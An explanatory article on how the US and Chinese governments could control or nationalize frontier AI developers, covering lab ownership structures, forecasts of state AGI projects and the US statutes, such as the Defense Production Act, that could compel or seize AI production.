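# Nationalization and State Control of Frontier AI Developers

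## What it means for a state to control an AI developer

Nationalization is the transfer of a company, or of its controlling ownership, to the state. Governments have nationalized railroads, banks, oil companies and power stations. Nationalization is now discussed for frontier AI developers, or labs, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has taken over one of its leading labs, but both have gained some influence over what the labs build, whom they serve and when they release a model. Much of the debate is about how far that influence will grow. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, describes formal seizure as "only the outer edge of a broader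 continuum".

### What a lab owns and what it depends on

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed a Form S-1, the document that US companies must submit before they first sell shares to the public. The filing describes the company's business in unusual detail. Much of what makes Anthropic valuable would be hard for a new owner to keep.

An AI developer's central asset is its model weights, the files of numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run and modify the model without the company's help. Anthropic lists foreign states and its own insiders among those who might steal its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from US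 companies and so has fuller access to them than Washington does.

Training and running a model also take compute, meaning chips and data centers, and Anthropic rents most of its compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the machines on which Claude runs. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future purchases of cloud capacity, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases, and it owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard) likens the labs to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid connections, gas turbines and computing power. That comparison fits Google, which owns its data centers, better than Anthropic, whose new owner would inherit leases for most of its compute.

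An AI developer's staff and customers can leave after a state takes it over. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the filing's figure of about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Roughly 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of that year came from business customers who pay by use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. A government that seized the company would immediately get its model weights and its bills, but would then have to persuade the engineers, customers and cloud hosts to stay.

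### Why governments care

Cyber operations are the most immediate reason for a state to want control. Anthropic claims that Mythos, its most capable model in early 2026, outperforms humans at some cybersecurity tasks, and it gave the model only to selected companies and to organizations responsible for critical software. According to The Cairo Review, the press had reported by June that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Weapons are another reason. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that people could misuse AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). Economic size is a third reason. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the company's target valuation as $1.4 trillion.

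The Cairo Review concludes from the Mythos decision that a lab that withholds a model as too dangerous for general release has already granted the main premise of state control, because it has accepted that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. If a model needs restrictions, someone must impose them, but the argument does not settle whether that should be the developer, an independent body, a court or a ministry, or whether the state should be able to use the model itself.

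### Ownership and control

Control of a lab consists of several powers, and it helps to name them. Five decision rights matter most:

- to hold the weights;
- to direct training, which includes choosing what to build and how much compute to spend on it;
- to approve release, also called release authority: the power to decide whether a model becomes available and to whom;
- to set permitted uses, for example by forbidding or requiring military ones;
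- to take the profits.

In a small firm with one owner, the same person has all five. Large technology companies separated them long before any government took an interest. According to Porcaro, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but controls 61% of the votes. A nonprofit with 26% of OpenAI's stock can appoint its entire board.

Anthropic has gone further in separating votes from economic interest. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single "Class F" share, for an entity that the company's founders control, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust elects a majority of the directors through "Class T" stock, which also has no economic rights. Google and Amazon hold stock with an economic interest but no vote.

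Porcaro suggests that this design could let a government take control of Anthropic for far less than the company is worth. If a company has 100 million ordinary shares at $2 each, a government that must pay fair compensation could take all of them for $200 million, or take a controlling 51% for $102 million. At Anthropic, it could in principle take only the founders' share and the trust's stock. Private investors would keep nearly all the economic value, so the compensation might fall far below $1.4 trillion. Porcaro grants that the approach would be novel, that a court might view it with skepticism and that engineers could leave.

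### The range of state control

Many arrangements fall between a lab that answers only to its shareholders and one that the government owns. The list below orders them from least to most state control, with a test for each.

1. Disclosure: must the developer report its training runs, test results or accidents to the state?
2. Government testing: do state experts examine the model themselves?
3. Release approval: can an official stop a release by withholding consent?
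4. Dependence on contracts: would the loss of government business force the developer to change its plans?
5. Compelled priority: must the developer fill the state's orders ahead of all others, willing or not?
6. Shareholding: does the state own some of the shares while private investors own the rest?
7. Temporary seizure: do officials run the company for a time, with a duty to hand it back?
8. Full ownership: does the state own the whole company, with no date for its return?
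9. State monopoly: does a private company break the law if it trains a frontier model at all?

The United States has used several of these forms of control, some only in part. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. He relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets a president prioritize defense orders and direct industrial resources. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary 30-day channel through which labs can give officials access to a model before release, but it did not require a license.

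Congress has passed no law giving officials the power to approve releases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked on November 30, 2026 for government authority to block training runs and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", arguing that small firms, unlike large labs, cannot absorb the cost of such rules.

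The Pentagon and Anthropic have a contract dispute over which military uses the company may refuse. The US government owns a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its equity. Some states own AI labs outright, though on a smaller scale. Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* points to public labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. A ban on private frontier training remains theoretical. In *A Short History of US Nationalization and What It Means for AI* (2026), the anonymous newsletter TBPN Digest compares such a ban to the prohibition on private nuclear weapons.

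The list is ordered by distance from an ordinary private company, which is only a rough guide to power. A state with a 5% non-voting stake in a lab has less influence over its next model than a state that owns no shares but can veto releases. Governments can also skip steps or combine them. A wartime government could go from disclosure to seizure in a week, and a state can combine testing, contracts and a shareholding in the same lab.

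### One lab under three regimes

Suppose a company called Tern has trained a model that finds software flaws better than almost any human. Tern rents its data centers from two cloud companies, and its founders hold most of the votes. Tern wants to sell the model to banks so they can repair their systems. The defense ministry wants to keep the model out of circulation and use it against foreign networks.

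Under the first regime, all of Tern's shares stay privately owned, but Tern needs a permit for large training runs and an official's signature for each release, and the state decides which uses are lawful and which are compulsory. Under the second, a public wealth fund buys 60% of Tern's stock in non-voting shares. Under the third, the state buys the whole company and hires Tern's former managers to run it. Tern then becomes a contractor-operated laboratory, which is a facility that the government owns and a company or university runs under contract.

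| Decision right | Licensed private lab | Public stake of 60%, no votes | State-owned, contractor-operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights | Company, under state security rules | Company | State |
| Direct training | Company, with a state permit for large runs | Company | Contractor, within a program the state sets |
| Approve release | State | Company | State |
| Set permitted uses | State | Company | State |
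| Take the profits | Private shareholders | State 60%, private shareholders 40% | State, after the contractor's fee |

The ministry wins the argument about the banks under the licensing regime, where the state owns nothing, but loses it under the second regime, even though the public owns most of the company. It wins again when the state owns everything, but the researchers then work for a contractor and can resign, and the ministry cannot improve the model without them.

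Real cases resemble the first two columns. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to the prospectus cited in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. While they were in force, the government in effect had release authority over a private company's products without a seat on its board. It did not direct Anthropic's training or take its profits. According to The Cairo Review, it is still unclear who has the authority to decide such cases. Amazon's cloud arm reportedly alerted officials to the problem, so a cloud provider may also have some control over a developer.

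The Cairo Review describes China as a more settled case of control without ownership. The party-state can steer private labs through registration rules, compute allocation, procurement and direct instructions, so it has less need to expropriate them.

State ownership without control is, for now, mostly a proposal. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends that governments hold stakes of about 1% to 5% through a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with voting rights capped or suspended. He also warns that a state that profits from a lab may hesitate to investigate it or enforce competition law against it, so a stake without votes could give the company influence over the government.

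### The meaning of soft nationalization

Soft nationalization is growing state control through contracts, security rules, testing and pressure while ownership stays private. It covers the first five steps on the list above when several of them apply to the same company. A reporting requirement alone is ordinary regulation. Drug makers, for example, need official approval to sell a medicine but are not generally considered nationalized. The term becomes useful when the state also wants the product for its own use, officials decide case by case instead of under general rules, and the company is in no position to refuse.

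Writers use "nationalization" to mean different things. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* calls equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships "soft" and outright government ownership "hard", and opposes both because they replace competition with plans and pressure from above. Kalash counts subsidies, export controls and compute allocation as the beginnings of nationalization and concludes that it has already begun. The Cairo Review also holds that soft nationalization is "already underway" in the United States, but says the country is far from formal nationalization. Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly each writer defines the word. A claim that a state has taken control of a lab can be checked once it specifies which of the five decision rights has moved to the state and whether the state can keep it over the company's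 objection.

### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether governments will go further and what would follow, and none is conclusive alone. Forecasts address the future directly, but most rely on the forecasters' judgment about events without close precedent. Statutes and court rulings establish what a government may lawfully do, but not whether it will want to, and emergencies often test those legal limits.

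Past takeovers, such as those of railroads and atomic research, are the only record of what states did with the industries they seized. None of those industries had an asset that fits on a few disks and staff with job offers from rivals nearby. The events of 2025 and 2026 in the United States and China involve AI developers, but they are few and recent, and the governments have kept part of the record secret. Evidence on how labs work helps predict whether a state could run one, but it comes largely from the labs, which have an interest in the answer. Theoretical arguments, such as those about whether a single state project would be safer than a race between companies, can cover situations that have not yet occurred. Their conclusions depend on assumptions about how officials and executives would behave, and those assumptions have to come from the other kinds of evidence.

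## Forecasts that governments will take over AGI development

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays about the future of AI. Chapter IV, "The Project", predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people do.

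### Why Washington would step in

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive: he says what will happen, whether or not it is good. His argument has five steps.

1. AGI will arrive within a few years, and superintelligence will follow quickly because AI systems will do the research that improves AI.
2. Superintelligence will decide wars. A lead of months could be enough, and the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
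3. Officials will recognize this late and then react all at once.
4. Private labs cannot manage the technology. They cannot stop Chinese spies from copying the weights, competition pushes them to neglect safety, and a chief executive would hold power comparable to command of nuclear weapons.
5. Regulation is too slow. Once AI improves itself, the situation will change every week, and someone will have to make wartime decisions on ambiguous data.

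Aschenbrenner supports the third step with two historical cases. In early 2020 most American officials played down Covid, yet within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale bomb effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system hacks critical infrastructure or investigators find Chinese spies inside the labs. He predicts that a few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site and that superintelligence would exist by 2030.

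Aschenbrenner thought AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Kannegieter (2024) responded in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this date rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

Even if the date is right, the prediction depends on the third step. The fourth and fifth steps are reasons why a government project might be wise, but governments often don't act on good reasons. Aschenbrenner answers that officials will reach his conclusion once they see the danger. His Covid example only partly supports this, because the US government spent trillions of dollars during the pandemic but left the vaccine makers in private hands.

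### One merged project or many separate controls

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness predicts a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and the government rather than a military seizure of the labs. The companies' relationship to the Pentagon would resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily", and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. After the most dangerous period, the companies would return to civilian markets, much as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. The labs could therefore keep their private shareholders, but the state would direct training and decide on release.

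Cheng and Katzke answered in August 2024 that a new Manhattan Project was an unrealistic model. The parent companies of several labs were worth more than $1 trillion each and had built their long-term plans around AI. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition produced the country's lead, so they would be reluctant to end that competition. Most important, the government could meet its security needs at much lower cost by tightening its control over the existing companies. They called this soft nationalization and expected the government to turn to total nationalization only as a last resort.

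They listed thirteen groups of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight could range from regular reports to government officials stationed permanently inside the labs, like the resident inspectors that nuclear regulators keep at power plants. Personnel rules could range from security clearances to conscription, and controls on compute from a register of chips to state ownership of the largest clusters. The government could take a 10% to 25% shareholding, a golden share (a small stake with special powers such as a veto), a majority stake or the whole company.

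Cheng and Katzke used invented scenarios to illustrate the levers of government control. In one, Chinese advances in autonomous drones in 2029 lead the US government to demand security clearances for researchers, seats on the labs' boards and permits for advanced chips. In their only case of full nationalization, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design deadly viruses. The government bans private research of that type and buys the startup, a much smaller undertaking than taking over Google.

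The two forecasts differ more about competition between the labs than about who will own them. Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to stop competing and pool their researchers and chips under one chain of command, while Cheng and Katzke expect them to keep competing under separate managers, with more and more government conditions. Observers can check whether the labs are still competing without settling what counts as nationalization.

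### What could push a government further

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed forecast that includes state control. It tells the story of a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the scenario on trends, feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. They warn that the events after 2026 are much less certain than the earlier ones.

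In this scenario, China's leader begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, and over the next year the country's best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain late in 2026. In February 2027 the president considers nationalizing the company, but his advisers from the technology industry tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only adds security requirements to the contract. China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

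In the AI 2027 scenario, everyone working on the models of a fictional company called OpenBrain needs a security clearance by May 2027, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners and people who worry about AI safety. In August, officials prepare a plan to use the Defense Production Act to seize the data centers of weaker American labs and give them to OpenBrain, which is still a private company. This would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. State involvement goes further in one of the scenario's two endings, in which the United States combines its leading projects and an oversight committee of company leaders and officials ends up controlling a superintelligence.

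Paul Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review in mid-2026, expects a slower route in three stages. In the first, visibility, the state learns what labs are doing through model tests, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain a say over some releases, customers and training runs. Operational integration comes last, with secret versions of models, secure facilities and government priority for computing capacity. He thinks Washington would seriously consider formal nationalization only after these stages had failed or a crisis had struck. Four triggers could bring it to the third stage or beyond:

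- a model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking, biology or autonomous research, especially if its developer calls a general release unsafe;
- officials learn too late about a major training run or jump in capability, or cannot evaluate it themselves;
- the military comes to depend on frontier models and demands assured access and the power to override a developer;
- a rival country achieves a breakthrough or pairs frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

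Triolo's triggers partly describe events he had already seen. He considers Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos an early version of the first trigger. For China he gives separate conditions, including a crisis over Taiwan and a lab that becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance. Even under those conditions, he expects expropriation to be the last step.

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in March 2026, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told a technology summit that Silicon Valley would bring about nationalization if it took white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, according to Futurism. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, called this a "good point". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought that building AGI might be better as a government project, but that this did not seem "super likely on the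 current trajectory". The journalist Kevin Roose worried that the dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

Karp's trigger, unlike those of the other forecasters, does not require superintelligence. A government could act against labs that are unpopular and uncooperative even if their models improve slowly.

### The record to December 2026

Several of the predicted dates have not yet passed, so the table scores only the predictions due by December 2026 and marks the rest as open.

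| Forecast | Prediction | Situation in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Washington treats advanced AI as a grave security matter by 2026 or 2027 | Security agencies use frontier models, and the Pentagon has threatened a lab with the DPA | Came about, though a "somber" mood is hard to measure |
| Situational Awareness | Labs merge into a government project by 2027 or 2028 | The leading labs remain separate rivals | Open |
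| Cheng and Katzke | Control grows lever by lever, without total nationalization | Testing, contracts and export limits have expanded, with some reversals | Largely came about |
| *AI 2027* | China starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 | No leading Chinese lab is publicly known to be in state hands | Did not come about, on the public record |
| *AI 2027* | The Pentagon quietly expands its work with the leading lab in late 2026 | Military use grew earlier, amid a public dispute | Partly came about |
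| The Cairo Review | Disputes over releases strengthen the case for formal review powers | Anthropic's chief executive has asked for such powers, but Congress has not created them | Partly came about |
| Altman | A government AGI project is not very likely | No such project exists | Too vague to score |

Cheng and Katzke's forecast has the best record so far, but it was also the easiest to fulfill. Almost any new rule or contract counts as a lever, and "no total nationalization" was a safe prediction for just over two years. The evidence is mixed on their harder claim, that control would keep increasing. President Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting requirements in January 2025, and the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models. A critic also objected that ordinary contracts and some forms of oversight should not count as soft nationalization, and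 Cheng and Katzke largely accepted the point. Their case would be stronger if the state had permanently gained a power that the labs wanted to keep.

Triolo's stages have not happened in order. Anthropic had engineers working inside the National Security Agency, which belongs to his last stage, while the testing and disclosure in his first stage were still voluntary. The White House order of June 1, 2026 (date from Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*) kept both voluntary.

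In *AI 2027*, the fictional lab OpenBrain first holds back a model because of its dangers in January 2027, but Anthropic did so with Mythos in 2026. The scenario has so far been wrong about the politics, because OpenBrain tries hard to please the executive branch, whereas Anthropic publicly refused some military uses. Aschenbrenner also imagined that labs would join the national effort more or less willingly. Both forecasts treat Chinese espionage as a main reason for the state to take more control. In 2026 the pressure came largely from a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, its supplier, and from a reported flaw in a model's safeguards.

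None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's central prediction, which has until 2028 to come true. He expects the government to look idle until shortly before it acts, so inaction in the meantime is almost no evidence against the prediction.

### Interests, loose terms and self-fulfilling predictions

The forecasters have a stake in what governments do. Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, according to his note at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Trillions in government spending on chips would probably help such a fund, although a seizure of AI companies could hurt it. Karp's company sells to the military, and in his warning he urges other firms to do the same. Altman runs a lab that would lose its independence in a takeover. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules one day after the White House order. In July, Morin (2026), in *Issue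 #23* of the newsletter The Paranoidist, relayed press reports that Altman had proposed the 5% government stake. A chief executive's comments on nationalization may be part of a negotiation. These interests are a reason to check each forecast's premises separately, though they do not make the forecasts wrong.

Forecasts are also hard to score because writers use the word "nationalization" loosely. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) applies it to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, which would transfer only half of the big labs, while Aschenbrenner says his state-directed project need not be "literal nationalization".

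The forecasters also mostly express likelihood in words. Aschenbrenner calls a government project "inevitable", while Triolo calls hard nationalization "a crisis option". Percentages would allow a fairer comparison. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that never occurs scores 0.81, and one who gives 20% scores 0.04. Scoring forecasts this way requires a question about a specific government power with a fixed date, such as whether, on December 31, 2028, a US agency will have legal authority to block the release of a frontier model.

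Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. The year Aschenbrenner published his essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). He may have anticipated the idea or helped spread it. By 2026 a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which Triolo reads as early contingency planning.

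In the Cairo Review, Triolo raises a wider concern that executives who compare AI to nuclear weapons strengthen the case for exceptional state power over their own companies. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison because people use his chips for video games and medical imaging, though he also has a financial interest in selling them. Chinese officials may take the nuclear comparison as a sign of what Washington intends, and Triolo reports that Chinese analysts already cite the Anthropic dispute as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security. If Beijing then tightens control over its own labs, American officials will have a new reason to do the same.

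## US statutes for directing or taking private production

Forecasts of stronger state control assume that Washington has the legal power to exercise it or could quickly get it. Various US statutes already let officials require companies to fill government orders first, forbid sales, demand information or, in narrow circumstances, occupy a factory. Congress wrote most of these laws for companies that make physical goods, so it is often unclear how they apply to a lab that sells access to a model.

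### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Title II, one of its original seven titles, let the president requisition private property. In 1953 Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so the act's most direct power to take property lapsed more than 70 years ago.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a defense contract and perform it before its other work. Such a contract is called a rated order, and willfully refusing to comply is a crime. A company with a rated order must also place rated orders with its own suppliers. If the Pentagon placed one with Anthropic, the cloud companies that host Claude would have to give the same priority to the computing capacity needed for it.

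Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. The act's definition of "facilities" includes buildings, so it plausibly covers data centers. An allocation order could let one lab use another's data centers, as officials plan to do in *AI 2027*, without transferring ownership.

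Under Title III, the president can guarantee loans, lend directly, commit to purchases or subsidize production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Recent presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly when using these powers. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. A president could probably justify support for a lab's data centers on similar grounds. But a company can refuse Title III money, and the sums are small for this industry. The Pentagon's entire DPA budget request for fiscal year 2027, about $30.4 billion, is roughly 2% of Anthropic's target valuation.

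Title VII contains the act's definitions, a power to collect information and a procedure for voluntary agreements among companies. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defense against antitrust claims. President Trump invoked the procedure for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Labs could use this procedure to share safety research or to pool their work in the joint venture that Aschenbrenner predicts.

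### Expiry and proposed changes

Most of the DPA's powers expire on December 11, 2026. They lapsed in October 2025, and Congress has since extended them to January 30, 2026, then to September 30 and then to December 11. The latest extension is one section of a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026) that President Trump signed on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). In late October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecast that Congress would pass full-year spending bills, another stopgap or a mixture of the two. Congress has reauthorized the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, so a long lapse would be unusual.

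During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but existing ones continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire, including the rules on voluntary agreements and the government's power to review foreign investments.

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the DPA's powers to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. In June, members of the House offered a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That version (House Rules Committee, 2026) would cap control over the civilian distribution of a material at one year, with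 a possible 180-day extension. The emergency requirement may restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and keep dozens in force. Still, an administration would have to tie an order against a lab to a particular emergency, and the lab could challenge that link in court.

### Reports on large training runs

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 relied on the power to collect information under Title VII of the Defense Production Act. It required AI companies to report their training of powerful models, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, their test results, and details of their computing clusters.

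The order set the initial reporting threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations for a training run, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, combined with fast internal networking. A cluster of that size, running at its peak, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

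The legal dispute over the order concerned the purpose of the information. Title VII allows the president to demand reports that are necessary or appropriate to administer the DPA. Defenders could argue that the government must know what AI developers can do before it can plan for national defense. Critics replied that Biden was regulating AI safety under a law about industrial supply, and some Republicans called the order "overreach". No court settled the question. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the order's precedent makes it harder for a lab to claim that the DPA does not cover AI at all. However, a precedent for requiring reports gives little support for ordering a lab to supply a product.

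### Three demands on a lab

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic during a contract dispute. Rozenshtein, analyzing the threat, considers whether the act can force a company to supply a product it does not already make, and whether a particular demand is for such a product.

Under an order to deliver an existing model, the Pentagon would buy Claude on the same terms as other customers, but its requests would be filled first. Title I allows the president to require that defense contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Rozenshtein regards this power as well established, and agencies regularly use it to buy software and computing services.

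A lab would have a better argument for refusing if the government wanted a model it did not sell. A Commerce Department regulation lets a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied", unless the department directs otherwise. It has a similar exception for items a company makes only for its own use and has never sold. Anthropic would struggle to use either exception for Mythos, because it supplied the model to selected customers. A lab could invoke both for an internal research model.

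James Baker, a law professor at Syracuse University and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, supports the narrower reading of the act. If Congress had meant to make companies accept orders for products they do not ordinarily supply, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". He notes that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency read the act more broadly.

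An order to deliver the model without the company's usage terms is harder to judge. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could argue that changing these terms does not create a new product, because the weights and capabilities stay the same. It could then rely on the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The Commerce regulation also lets a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", though the department can override this too.

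Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had earlier studied how the DPA applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favors the government. One reason for doubt is Baker's finding that the government has barely used that power since the Korean War, which has given courts little chance to define its limits. Past uses also concerned who would receive scarce goods. A contractual ban on mass surveillance does not make Claude scarce, so a court might decide that the government was using an allocation order to rewrite a contract.

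Even a successful order of this kind might not give the military what it wants, because a model's training can lead it to refuse requests that the contract allows. The government might therefore order the lab to retrain the model to remove its refusals.

The government has some textual support for an order to retrain a model. The DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and retraining could count as development. If the broad reading that Baker attributes to Homeland Security is correct, a company could not refuse on the grounds that it lacks such a product. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does. This strengthens Baker's demand for clear language. It also strengthens an objection under the major questions doctrine, which leads courts to expect clear authorization from Congress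 before they accept a claim to vast powers.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders to support their own proceedings, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to issue an order. The DPA would give the government a firmer basis because Congress designed it to compel production, but a court might still hesitate to make a company build something contrary to its own product's design. Forced retraining also raises free speech questions that the statute does not resolve. It is the most likely of the three demands to fail in court.

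Bullock thinks a lab that received such an order would most likely comply under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and within days ask a court to suspend it. A threat alone may also work, since a company must weigh the cost of litigation and the loss of a large customer. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get the result they want through consultation because a power is available, without using it.

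### Emergency powers, export controls and secrecy orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the main emergency economic statute. After declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president could use this power to freeze a foreign investor's stake in a lab or to stop the lab from serving customers in a named country. Biden's 2023 order used IEEPA to seek reports from cloud companies about foreign customers who trained large models.

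IEEPA does not let the president regulate the exchange of "informational materials". Judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A lab could try the same argument for a model's outputs or published weights.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the text. This limits how far the case supports Rozenshtein's argument against broad DPA orders, because the DPA expressly authorizes compulsion and a lab could not assume that all six justices would side with it. The decision still suggests that a majority of the court will not read a general verb as granting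 a major new power, even in an emergency.

Export controls can affect a lab faster. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models, which showed that export rules can also interrupt domestic service. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Officials can use export controls to stop a release but not to make a lab hand over its model or continue its research.

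Under the narrower Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if defense officials conclude that publishing the patent application would harm national security. Orders last a year and are renewable. An inventor who discloses the invention risks prison, and one who suffers losses because of the order can claim compensation. Labs can usually avoid these orders because they protect weights and training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

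### Seizing plants and condemning property

Some laws that let the government seize plants remain in force. Under Title 10 of the US Code, the government can order military supplies in wartime or when war is imminent. If a manufacturer refuses the order or will not supply at a reasonable price, officials can take immediate possession of the plant. The Military Selective Service Act grants a similar power that does not require a war, but only for articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program.

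These provisions would be hard to apply to an AI lab. A commercial chatbot is not exclusively military, and a court would have to decide whether access to a model is a "supply" and whether a data center is a "plant". Many of the computers that labs use belong to cloud companies, which may not have refused the government anything. Both provisions require the government to pay the owner, and neither transfers ownership.

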